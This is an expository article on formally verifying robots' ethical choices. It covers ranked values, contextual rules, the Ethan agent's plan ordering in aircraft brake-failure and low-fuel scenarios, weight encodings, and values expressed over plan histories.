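# Verifying a robot's ethical choices with ranked values and contextual rules

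## What it means to verify a machine's ethical choice

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that take account of right and wrong when they decide what to do. Some researchers in the field write down a machine's values, rank them by how bad it is to violate each, and then try to prove that the machine always acts on the ranking. Most of these machines are robots and vehicles that share space with people. A standard example is an unmanned aircraft that runs low on fuel with no safe place to land.

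In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote a small program for this case. The aircraft's fuel system raises an alert, the search for a safe landing site fails, and a route planner offers three alternatives: a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road. Each breaks a low-flying rule and puts something at risk. Given a written ranking of roads, power lines and bystanders, a computer can check that the aircraft never chooses a landing that the ranking puts below another one on offer, whatever combination of landings the planner returns. One can hardly prove that the road is the right place to land, since that depends on how much one cares about each of the things at risk.

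Dennis and colleagues wanted such proofs as evidence for aviation regulators. When a regulator certifies a piloted aircraft, it assumes that the pilot will not use the aircraft to commit murder and will disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to save lives. Nobody can check this about a human in advance, but engineers can inspect a program's decision rules, so a regulator can ask for evidence of how the program will choose.

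### Explicitly ethical machines

Many machines have something to do with ethics without reasoning about it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
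- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation at hand and can work out a resolution when they conflict.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

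A machine that reasons with ranked values is an explicit agent, though Moor allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, prefer implicit agents wherever they are adequate, because designers can evaluate an implicit agent's moral choices while they build it. Explicit reasoning becomes necessary when the machine will meet situations too complex or unpredictable for designers to evaluate its choices in advance. The aircraft combines the two approaches. In normal flight it follows plans that its designers have already checked against the Rules of the Air, and it compares values only when those plans run out or fail.

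An explicit agent still does not set its own standards. Dennis and Fisher (2024) conclude in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that the developer or deployer must ensure that the agent's reasoning is ethical, and so needs a way to verify that reasoning.

How much anyone can verify depends on how the machine got its ethics. In top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory or code and have the machine apply it. In bottom-up design, they supply examples of desirable and undesirable choices, and a learning algorithm works out how to judge new cases. Hybrid designs learn some of what a theory needs, then apply the theory through explicit rules. GenEth, which Dennis and Slavkovik describe in their survey, uses machine learning to turn the judgements of professional ethicists into a stated principle for comparing two actions. Under such a principle, a machine might choose the action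 that is worse for privacy because it is better for safety.

Long-established methods of program verification can handle explicit rules, whether a programmer wrote them or an algorithm learned them. Purely bottom-up systems are much harder to verify. For these, Dennis and Fisher expect probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions, and they concede that formal verification may be impossible for now, which would leave testing as the only option.

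### Agents with beliefs, and governors

To establish why a machine chose an option, a verifier needs a program that represents its reasons as separate items. The usual solution is a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an agent that has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. The agent adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records that it has eaten. A belief here is an entry in a store that both the program and a checking tool can read, and the term does not imply that the program has a mind.

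In an aircraft, the agent sits on top of conventional control systems. The autopilot continuously controls the flight to a destination, and the agent acts only when something, such as a fault, calls for a new decision. This division makes proof feasible. Flight has a huge and possibly infinite number of states, but the agent deals mostly with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the fuel is below the threshold, and a computer can work through their combinations.

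An ethical governor is a component that assesses proposed actions and blocks or reorders them on ethical grounds. Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an early one for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe how it works in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The governor intercepts commands from the weapon's planning system. If a command involves lethal force, the governor puts the evidence about the situation into logical form and tests it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the command if any prohibition is violated or any obligation is unmet. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target while keeping collateral damage low. The process depends on the weapon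 being able to tell targets from everything else, which Arkin's group called a major assumption.

A veto is useful as long as doing nothing is acceptable, as when a weapon holds its fire. An aircraft low on fuel has to land somewhere, and a governor that vetoed every landing that involved a violation would veto all three landings. Dennis and colleagues therefore treated values as soft constraints that the agent may violate when it has no better choice. They also moved the governor inside the agent, where it compares the plans before the agent commits to one.

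In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) examined a governor design in which a "consequence engine" estimates the likely outcome of each action and a safety and ethics logic then chooses an action. They found the design appealing but saw that it left doubt about what the finished governor would do, and this doubt is the reason for verifying a governor.

### Checking every possible run

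Model checking is an automated search through every possible run of a model or program for one that violates a stated property, whereas testing tries only some of the runs. If the model checker finds a violation, it returns that run as a counterexample.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. The property they check is that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. Because the sensor reports cannot be known in advance, the checker follows two branches wherever a report could arrive, one in which the sensors detect a survivor and one in which they do not. If the property holds on every branch, it holds whatever the sensors report. A failed proof can also reveal a bug. In a program for controlling a satellite, a failed proof revealed that a message arriving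 at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two positions at once.

Two pieces of notation recur in these properties. The temporal operator "always", written □, states that something holds at every moment of a run, so □(taxiing → cleared) means that the aircraft never taxis without clearance. The belief operator, written B, refers to the agent's store of information, so B taxiing means that the agent has it on record that the aircraft is taxiing. Fisher and colleagues combined the two for an aircraft agent and verified

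□(B taxiing → B cleared),

that is, whenever the agent believes that the aircraft is taxiing, it also believes that it has clearance.

The belief operators weaken the claim by design. If the robot's sensors cannot detect a survivor under rubble, the robot may leave that person behind without violating its property. Fisher and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that no model of the real world is exact. Verification therefore cannot cover everything that happens after a decision, but it can prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be dangerous. The restriction also distinguishes a machine that did harm because its information was wrong from one that went ahead despite believing its choice was dangerous, and the public would judge these cases very differently.

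Model checking is a form of verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification is the one people wanted. Dennis and Fisher have used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, a code from science fiction whose shortcomings they call obvious, as a test code for a robot. Proving that the robot obeys the laws verifies it, but doesn't show that anyone should want such a robot. Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2018 that programmers may implement the stated rules wrongly, or the rules may fail to express the values behind them. Both mistakes are possible even with a modest set of rules, since the principle behind one care robot divided the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions. One way to validate the values is to ask the people affected to approve them, though people can do so without foreseeing what the values imply.

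### Total orders, partial orders and lexicographic comparison

A specification with ranked values must define what kind of ranking it uses. For example, the values might be not harming people, not harming animals, and not damaging property.

A total order makes any two violations comparable. For example, harming people might be worse than harming animals, and harming animals worse than damaging property. The literature on ethical agents allows ties, so a ranking that treats harm to animals and damage to property as equally bad also counts as total (many mathematicians would call it a total preorder). A partial order may leave some pairs without a comparison. It might rank harming people as worse than either of the other two, but leave harm to animals and damage to property unranked against each other. When two violations tie, the machine may treat them as equally bad and pick either option,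 but when they have no comparison, it has no basis for a choice and the designers have to add a rule for what happens then.

One option can violate several values, so ranking the values is not enough to rank the options. The usual solution is lexicographic comparison. Like alphabetical ordering, it compares options on the gravest rank first and uses lesser ranks only to break ties. Suppose harm to people ranks as gravest, followed by harm to animals and then damage to property. Landing A harms an animal and damages a barn, landing B harms an animal but damages nothing, and landing C damages a barn, a fence and a parked car. All three tie on harm to people because nobody gets hurt. C comes first because it harms no animal. A and B tie on harm to animals, and B ranks ahead of A because it damages no property.

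C would still rank first if it destroyed a whole street of empty houses, because under this rule no amount of property damage outweighs harm to an animal. This makes the rule simple to state and check, but adopting a lexicographic ranking is also a strong moral commitment.

### A property that can stand in for "does the right thing"

Model checking requires a definite criterion for whether a run breaches a property. Ideally, that property would be that the machine always does the right thing, but ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer. In the best-known dilemma, from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In other versions, a bystander pushes a person into the trolley's path, or a surgeon kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. Each version trades one life for five, yet people's verdicts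 shift with small changes in the telling, and for many versions there is no general agreement. Nobody can therefore supply a criterion for these cases that everyone accepts.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys the field and finds no consensus on which ethical theory to implement, how to implement it or how to validate the result, and no generally accepted test cases. Many researchers use dilemmas as a substitute benchmark and count an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. This gives engineers something to measure, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of which resolution is right.

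Moor proposed judging machines roughly as people judge one another, by comparing their decisions with human judgements and assessing the justifications they give when asked. He accepted that the standards would be somewhat fuzzy. A record of such assessments can become convincing over time, but it covers only the situations that someone has tried.

Researchers who wanted proofs changed the property instead. What they check is that the machine never takes an option worse than another it knows of, by the stated ranking. The values together with their ranking make up the machine's ethical policy, and in the notation above the property reads roughly

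□(selected(p) → there is no plan q with B available(q) and q ≻ p),

where q ≻ p means that q is more ethical than p under the policy. Dennis and colleagues put the result in terms of excuses: when their agent does something unethical, it does so because it has no more ethical option. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* (the abbreviation stands for multi-agent systems) follows a similar path. It derives a set of formal properties from a rule that orders conflicting moral rules, so that a proof of the properties shows that the agent follows the ordering.

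The substitute question has a definite answer even in a dilemma, and if two options tie, either is acceptable. Its weakness is that it relies on the stated ranking and the options the machine knows of. An aircraft that ranked property above people would pass by landing in the field with people in it. An aircraft with a sensible ranking would also pass if it landed on the road because its planner did not list an empty field nearby.

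Many situations are not dilemmas, and these can help test the ranking itself. Few would dispute that the aircraft should use an empty field if there is one. Dennis and Fisher (2024) therefore add a second type of property, which states the right answer for a particular scenario, and they check that the machine gives it. A failure can show that the values or their order are wrong even when the code applies them perfectly.

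### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence answer different questions about these machines. Theoretical work examines whether the scheme makes sense, which depends on whether a violation always belongs to a single action and whether values fit into one ranking. Model checking can establish whether a program follows its policy in every case the model contains. Proofs from theorem provers (programs that derive a property from axioms by logical steps) and from constraint solvers address similar questions about machines of other designs, some of which learn their behaviour. A case report of a faulty encoding in a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire shows how an error can survive in rules that look right to the people who wrote them.

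Trials with robots and people can test two things that no proof can: whether the machine's predictions hold in a real room, and whether people accept what it does. Dennis and Slavkovik report a check that calculated how likely a robot was to rescue a person from danger, using a simplified model on a five-by-five grid. The probabilities differed greatly from those in the physical experiments, largely because the modelled environment differed from the robot's real one.

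## How ranked values and contextual rules select a plan

Dennis and colleagues presented the low-fuel aircraft and its ethical agent in a 2013 conference paper. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, a 2016 journal article by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, revised the scheme. In both versions, designers rank the values and specify what counts as violating them in each kind of situation. A planner lists the violations that each proposed plan risks, and the agent compares the lists.

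### Values, contexts and ranks

The 2013 version starts from four values: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage self (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). Dennis and colleagues rank them as

f₄ ≽ f₃ ≽ f₂ ≽ f₁,

where fᵢ ≽ fⱼ means that violating fᵢ is more ethical than violating fⱼ. Harming people is therefore the gravest violation and damaging property the least grave.

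Values this general leave open what the aircraft should avoid at a given moment. Moving ten metres to the left may put people at risk when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. The designers therefore list substantive concerns, which are concrete outcomes that count as violating a value in a particular context. In the prototype, each phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing, is a context. The notation for a concern is E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is the outcome, and i is the rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher number means a graver violation. If the outcomes φ₁ to φ₄ violate the values f₁ to f₄ in context c, the policy for that context is

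E(c, φ₁, 4), E(c, φ₂, 3), E(c, φ₃, 2), E(c, φ₄, 1).

The agent stores only these ranked concerns. Dennis and colleagues left out the link from each concern back to its value because the designers know every context in advance and the aircraft is in only one at a time. This kept the program simple but allowed the two rankings to become inconsistent. In the general ranking, damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property. In the brake-failure and low-fuel scenarios, damage to the aircraft ranks lowest, below damage to airport hardware or infrastructure. The aircraft would make the same choices under either ranking in these two scenarios, but in a scenario where the difference mattered, nothing in the program would reveal it.

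The 2016 version ranks the values themselves, which it calls principles. Dennis and Fisher repeated its main definitions in 2024. An abstract ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to allow or cause φ to be false. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on them, with ties allowed. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂, so the most important principles are at the bottom of the order. Every policy includes an empty principle, Eφ₀, which always holds and is at the top of the order, so violating any real principle is strictly worse than violating none.

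Under a contextual ethical rule, doing a given action in a given context counts as violating a given principle. For example, a designer might write a rule under which moving ten metres to the left while taxiing counts as violating "do not harm people", and write no such rule for cruising flight. The principles keep the same ranking in every context, and the context determines only which actions violate which principles. This makes the kind of mismatch found in the 2013 examples less likely, because there is no second set of ranks to keep consistent with the first.

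In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain that the agent holds the ranked principles but relies on external entities to identify which of its possible actions affect those principles. Dennis and colleagues' main claim in the 2016 paper is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". This qualification, which the summary of the 2013 paper lacks, allows for the agent's dependence on external entities.

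Nallur objects that the 2016 scheme assumes a single, foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The second part of the objection is mistaken, because the agent is designed to choose among several plans. The first part is close to an assumption that Dennis and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2013. Their aircraft passes through many contexts, but only one at a time, and the designers foresaw them all.

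Dennis and colleagues also pointed out that rankings from overlapping contexts can't always be compared. Suppose one context ranks φ₁ at 1 and φ₂ at 2, while another ranks φ₁ at 1 and φ₃ at 2. For an aircraft in both contexts, φ₂ and φ₃ are each worse than φ₁, but neither can be ranked against the other because the two 2s belong to separate scales. For unforeseen contexts, they suggested giving each context its own software agent. The aircraft would send this agent its general values, but not its ranking, and receive a list of the outcomes that would violate those values in that context. They left both the handling of overlapping contexts and the use of these agents to future work.

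### The Ethan agent

Dennis and colleagues built the 2013 scheme into a programming language for BDI agents called Ethan, which extends an earlier language called Gwendolen. A programmer supplies a Gwendolen agent with a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal, a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body of steps to carry out. Ethan keeps this structure and adds a record of the plans already tried, a ranked list of concerns, and a way to ask for more plans. Its cycle runs as follows:

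1. The agent adopts a goal and looks in its library for a plan whose guard holds. It presumes that these normal plans are ethical.
2. It carries out a plan and records that it has tried it for this goal. From then on it excludes the plan, even if the guard still holds.
3. If it has no untried plan left, it sends the goal to an external planner, along with the concerns that apply in the current context.
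4. The planner returns new plans, each with an annotation that lists the concerns it risks violating.
5. The agent carries out the least bad of these plans. If that plan fails, it moves on to the least bad of the rest.

The agent needs a record of the plans it has tried because a plan keeps its place in the ranking even after it fails, and the agent would otherwise keep choosing it. The record lets the agent move on to the next plan in the ranking, as the aircraft does in another scenario when an oncoming aircraft keeps matching its turns. "The least bad option" in this scheme therefore means the least bad option that the agent has not yet tried for its current goal.

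In her lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis calls this arrangement "ethical reasoning as a fall back". She contrasts systems that confine ethics to one component, which guides or constrains the rest, with systems that treat every decision as an ethical one. Ethan is the first kind, so the scheme relies on someone having checked the normal plans properly.

The planner receives the list of concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the whole policy and having it return only the best plan, but decided against this because they thought revealing the aircraft's policy to the planner could be undesirable. Leaving the ethical comparison to the agent, as Ethan does, also helps with verification, because planning systems are inherently hard to verify, as Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018.

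The prototype had no general planner. For each scenario, Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in that returned a fixed set of plans with the annotations already attached. The scenarios therefore show what the agent does with a set of annotations, but they do not test whether a working planner could produce correct ones in time.

### The plan order

To choose between two annotated plans, the agent needs a rule for comparing sets of violations. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. With one correction, the 2013 definition makes p₁ more ethical than p₂, written p₁ ≻ p₂, in either of two cases:

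1. S₂ contains a concern that outranks every concern in S₁.
2. For some rank i, S₁ contains fewer concerns of rank i than S₂ does, and each concern in S₁ of a rank above i has exactly one counterpart of the same rank in S₂.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical, written p₁ ∼ p₂.

The correction is in the first case, which as printed requires a concern in S₂ that outranks every concern in S₂. This can never hold, because no concern outranks itself. The second S₂ is apparently a misprint for S₁. The misprint doesn't affect the result, because the second case already covers everything the corrected first case would. If the worst concern in S₂ outranks everything in S₁, then S₁ has no concerns at that rank, which is fewer than S₂ has, and none above it that need a counterpart.

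When concerns share a rank, the words "exactly one" are best read as meaning that the concerns pair off one to one. Suppose two plans violate the same two rank-4 concerns and differ only in lower-ranked ones. Under a literal reading, each rank-4 concern in S₁ matches two in S₂, so the second case fails and the plans count as equally ethical despite their difference.

Counting gives a simpler statement of the same order. If nₖ(p) is the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates, then

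p₁ ≻ p₂ exactly when nₖ(p₁) < nₖ(p₂) at the highest rank k where the two numbers differ.

This is lexicographic comparison. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines an order of this kind for robots by counting the values that each plan satisfies at each level. It also defines a stricter version that compares sets of values, in which a plan is better at a level only if it satisfies every value that the other plan satisfies there and at least one more. The two versions differ when two values share a level and each plan violates a different one. Counting then gives a tie and the agent moves on to the next level, whereas comparing sets stops at that level and leaves the two plans unranked. Ethan counts values, and can therefore always compare two plans.

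In ordering plans, the number of violations matters only among concerns of equal rank. Nallur omits this restriction and summarises the order as a preference for the plan with the fewest violations. Dennis and colleagues come close to the same summary when they say that they favour plans that violate the fewest concerns "both in number and in gravity".

Dennis's slides give a version that is easier to apply by hand. It removes the violations that the two plans share, then compares the worst remaining violation in each plan. If these are equally bad, the plan with more remaining violations is worse. This last step can disagree with the 2013 definition when concerns share ranks. For example, one plan might have two remaining violations of rank 3, while the other has one of rank 3 and two of rank 1. The second plan is worse under the slides' version because it has three violations rather than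 two, but the first is worse under the 2013 definition because it has more violations at the most serious rank. A verifier would have to know which version the designers meant.

Exact ties remain possible. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) apply the same counting rule to an AI system's possible actions, and their program reports any tie explicitly. The tie can then be referred to a person, broken by adding another value, or settled on non-ethical grounds. They argue that settling a tie arbitrarily without saying so would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

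### A brake failure

In the first scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway for take-off when its brakes fail. Ahead of it, a manned aircraft is crossing the runway. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. Four concerns apply, with these ranks:

- Do not damage own aircraft (1)
- Do not collide with airport hardware (2)
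- Do not collide with people (3)
- Do not collide with manned aircraft (4)

The planner returns three routes. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft and the runway lights, so it violates ranks {1, 2}. Turning right risks damage to the aircraft and a collision with the member of staff, so it violates {1, 3}. Continuing straight risks hitting the manned aircraft, so it violates {4}.

The agent starts at rank 4, where only the route straight on has a violation. That route therefore comes last, even though it has the fewest violations overall. At rank 3, only the right turn has a violation, so the agent turns left.

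The annotation for the right turn appears to be incomplete. There are runway lights on that side too, so a right turn should also risk hitting airport hardware and violate {1, 2, 3}. The agent would still turn left, because the collision with the member of staff already ranks the right turn lower. But the agent cannot notice the omission, since it accepts the planner's annotations as given.

Dennis and colleagues' program listing for this scenario contains a second slip. It reverses the ranks given in the text, assigning 4 to damage to the aircraft and 1 to a collision with the manned aircraft. If the agent applied the plan order to those numbers, it would prefer to go straight on, then to turn right, and would turn left only as a last resort. The ranks in the text must be the intended ones, because the aircraft turns left in their account, and their listing for the oncoming-aircraft scenario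 gives the highest number to the gravest concern.

### A low fuel alert

The low-fuel scenario has five concerns:

- Do not damage own aircraft (1)
- Obey the 500-foot low-flying rule (2)
- Do not collide with objects on the ground (3)
- Do not damage critical infrastructure (4)
- Do not collide with people (5)

Landing in the field with power lines violates {4, 3, 2, 1}, landing in the field with people violates {5, 2}, and landing on the empty public road violates {4, 2}.

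At rank 5, the field with people comes last. The other two landings tie at rank 4 because both put infrastructure at risk. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

The agent's choice here depends on little of the ranking. The power-line landing violates every concern that the road landing violates and two more, so the agent would prefer the road to the power lines under any ranking of the five concerns. Landing on the road and landing in the field with people both violate the low-flying rule, so the choice between them depends only on whether a collision with people is worse than damage to infrastructure. Anyone disputing the agent's choice would have to dispute that judgement or the annotations.

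The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the concerns. In their 2024 account, Dennis and Fisher describe the same emergency using only the four general values, and they add the option of landing in an empty field, which violates none of them. Landing among power lines and landing on the road now violate the same single value, "do not damage property", so the two tie if the empty field is unavailable. Under the 2013 concerns, the road is clearly better. The coarser list is easier to rank and explain, but it leaves out a difference that most people would want the aircraft to consider.

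Nobody seems to have a settled method for choosing the right level of detail. Dennis and Fisher observed in 2018 that Ethan treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety. They described deciding what makes a suitable basic unit for ethical reasoning as both a practical and a philosophical challenge.

### Writing the ranking as weights

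Designers could get the same choices by giving each concern of rank i a weight of 2ⁱ, adding the weights of the concerns that each plan violates, and picking the plan with the lowest total.

| Scenario | Plan | Ranks violated | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 2, 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Brake failure | Turn right | 3, 1 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Brake failure | Straight on | 4 | 16 |
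| Low fuel | Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 |
| Low fuel | Field with people | 5, 2 | 32 + 4 = 36 |
| Low fuel | Public road | 4, 2 | 16 + 4 = 20 |

The lowest totals are 6 for turning left and 20 for the public road, and the other plans keep the same order as before. The method works because each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights. One violation of rank k adds 2ᵏ to the total, while one violation at every lower rank adds only 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 2.

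Scoring plans with powers of two may not match the plan order when several concerns share a rank. In the scenario with the oncoming aircraft, two of the Rules of the Air share rank 2, and colliding with objects on the ground has rank 3. A plan that broke both rules would total 4 + 4 = 8, the same as a plan that risked only the collision, but the plan order prefers the plan that breaks the two rules.

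The repair is to make each weight larger than the combined weight of every concern below it. If rank j contains mⱼ concerns and each has weight wⱼ, the condition is

wₖ > m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₖ₋₁wₖ₋₁.

The smallest whole numbers that satisfy it are w₁ = 1 and, for higher ranks, wₖ = (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)…(mₖ₋₁ + 1). For the oncoming aircraft, where rank 1 is empty, this gives weights of 1, 3 and 6 for ranks 2, 3 and 4. Breaking both rules then has a total weight of 2, and the collision has a weight of 3. A simpler method is to use powers of m + 1, where m is the largest number of concerns at any rank. With at most one concern per rank, this gives powers of two again.

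These weights show only which outcomes are worse, not how much worse. Drechsler and Plump make the same point about the priority numbers in their program, where protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. Any other numbers in the same order would give the same choices, so life does not count as twice as valuable as truth. In a weighted sum, the sizes of the weights matter too. Dennis and Fisher describe robots whose consequence engines score each option by combining how close people are to danger, how close the robot is to danger, and how close the robot is to its goal. Depending on the weights, a large enough gain on one of these measures can make up for a loss on another.

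The encoding also depends on a simplification by Dennis and colleagues, who consider only whether a plan violates a concern and ignore the degree. Landing among twenty people has the same annotation as landing near one, and a slight risk of a collision has the same one as a near certainty. Each concern can therefore add its weight only once. If the agent counted every damaged building separately, with no upper limit, no fixed set of weights could reproduce the ranking, because enough buildings would outweigh a person.

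### Prima facie duties

Charisi and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the scheme, describe its ethical theory in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* as a version of the one the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed in 1930. Dennis's slides present it under the heading "Implementation of Prima Facie Duties", using Ross's term. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise or not harming others, is one that a person ought to fulfil unless it conflicts with a weightier duty in the case at hand.

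Drechsler and Plump's program most resembles Ethan in how it treats an overridden value. In their example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, and giving false information violates truthfulness. The program compares the two options and chooses the lie because life has the higher priority, so it needs no rule that permits lying to save a life. It can still report the lie as a violation, which lets a reader of its output tell a justified choice from one that involved no conflict. Ethan's annotations likewise show that the aircraft that lands on the road has broken the low-flying rule.

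The main difference is that Ethan's ranking stays fixed throughout a context, while Ross left it to judgement which duty is weightier in a particular case. For Ross, a trivial promise might give way to another duty where a solemn one would not. Ethan cannot make that distinction, because its ranking is fixed and it has no measure of how serious a violation is.

Machines that score duties by degree come closer to Ross in this respect. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes a machine whose duties include honouring commitments, doing good to a patient and preventing persistent immobility. Under one part of its principle, the machine prefers one action to another if the first is at least 2 points better at preventing immobility, no more than 1 point worse on commitments and no more than 2 points worse on the patient's good. A large gain on one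 duty can thus justify a small loss on another, and no duty always comes first. However, this principle is more complicated, and somebody has to justify a threshold for each duty, whereas Ethan's designers have to justify only a ranking.

Drechsler and Plump depart from Ross in the opposite direction. They let designers mark some values as hard. Their program rejects any action that violates a hard value if another action violates none. If every action violates a hard value, the program reports that no admissible action exists. In Ethan, every value is soft.

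### Contrary-to-duty obligations

Dennis and colleagues also compare their ranked concerns with contrary-to-duty obligations, which logicians use to describe what people ought to do after failing in another duty. For example, a driver ought not to damage a parked car, but one who does ought to leave a name and telephone number.

In Ethan, all the concerns for a context apply at once, whatever the agent has already violated. Landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines both violate the concern about infrastructure, and the aircraft lands on the road because of the concern about objects on the ground, which still applies. That concern would have counted equally if neither landing had threatened any infrastructure.

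As a result, a ranked list cannot directly express the driver's second obligation. An aircraft that damages a road on landing should perhaps warn approaching traffic, but a concern about failing to warn makes little sense before the damage has happened. Designers could treat the aftermath as a separate context with its own concerns. The agent's program already changes context during a flight, switching from cruising to emergency avoidance when another aircraft approaches head-on.

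## When no single action violates the value

Contextual ethical rules suit cases in which a single action does the harm, but many violations involve no such action. A robot can do several harmless things that add up to harm, fail to do something it should have done, or act alongside others so that their combined actions cause harm.

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, see a limitation in Dennis and colleagues' 2016 scheme: it can handle only values that a single action can violate, because its rules map specific actions, or their absence, to violations. (LTL is linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time.) Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, read the same scheme as judging plans by their ultimate consequences. Both readings have some basis, since the designers write rules about actions and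 the agent then compares plans.

Ethan's planner labels whole plans, so a label can list a violation even when no single step violates the value. But the planner then needs a definition of when a whole plan violates a value. Dennis and colleagues didn't have to supply one because they wrote the prototype's labels by hand.

### Two exits

Suppose a robot works in a storeroom with two exits, A and B, and one of its values is to keep at least one exit open. It parks a pallet in front of A and later locks B. Neither act alone violates the value, but together they shut everyone in.

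The designers can write a rule that locking B violates the value in the context "A is blocked". That rule has no effect if the robot locks B first and then blocks A, so they need a second rule that blocking A violates the value in the context "B is locked". With both rules, shutting the last exit always registers as a violation. The rules attribute the violation to whichever act comes later, even though the two acts have the same result in either order.

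This matters if the robot judges one action at a time. Suppose it also has to lock B at closing time, and it can leave the pallet either in front of A or in an aisle, where the pallet would look slightly untidy. Blocking A violates no value at that moment, so the robot does it. If it cannot move the pallet again before closing time, it must either shut people in or leave the building unlocked. A robot that compared plans for the whole evening would have put the pallet in the aisle.

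Labels on whole plans can also fail if they go out of date. Suppose Ethan's planner returns two plans, one that includes blocking exit A and one that includes locking exit B, and labels both harmless because both exits are open at the time. If the agent blocks A and the rest of that plan fails, the agent may then lock B, relying on a label that is no longer true. Asking for new labels after every failure would fix this.

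With more exits, the contexts multiply. If at least k of n exits must stay open, closing an exit breaks the value whenever exactly k are open. There are C(n, k) ways for exactly k exits to be open, and k exits that the robot could close in each, so the designers need

k × C(n, k)

rules. For ten exits, that means 10 rules if one exit must stay open, 90 if two must, and 1,260 if five must. If each context has to settle the status of every exit, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts.

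Most of these rules are needed only because the contexts name individual exits. With a single context, "exactly five exits are open", one rule against closing any of them would be enough. But someone has to notice that only the number of open exits matters, and the robot has to keep count.

### Medicine that never arrives

No single action violates the value "eventually deliver the medicine", because a hospital robot that recharges, waits for a lift or runs another errand can still deliver the medicine afterwards. If it keeps doing such things forever, the medicine never arrives, even though no step ruled out delivery. Verification researchers call this value a liveness property, because no finite part of an endless run is enough to violate it, whereas any violation of a safety property, such as "some exit stays open", shows up at a definite moment.

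A rule against omitting an action does not solve this. If "not delivering" counted as a violation whenever a ward was waiting, the robot would be in violation at every moment of its journey there.

A deadline helps more, because a duty with a time limit has a definite moment of breach. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, by Scandurra, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, works with rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. It extends these when–then–unless rules with response delays and a clause that temporarily suspends a rule.

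There may still be no single action to blame. Suppose the medicine is due at 6:00 and the trip takes twenty minutes. If the robot hasn't left by 5:40, it will be late, but a rule that checks only the deadline won't detect the failure until 6:00. If the robot was recharging at 5:40 because it had spent the afternoon on errands, the errands explain the failure better than the recharging does, even though each errand was harmless.

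### Values as formulas over histories

In their 2022 paper, Grandi and colleagues attach values to histories instead of actions. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions that a plan produces, and a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Their model includes an action theory, which gives two conditions for each action a and fact p:

- γ⁺(a, p) is the condition under which doing a makes p true.
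- γ⁻(a, p) is the condition under which doing a makes p false.

If both conditions hold, or neither does, p does not change. Only one agent acts, and its actions always have the listed effects, so each plan produces exactly one history from a given starting state.

Each value is a formula in linear temporal logic for finite histories. Besides "not", "and" and "or", the logic has these operators:

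- Xφ: φ holds at the next moment.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds until then.
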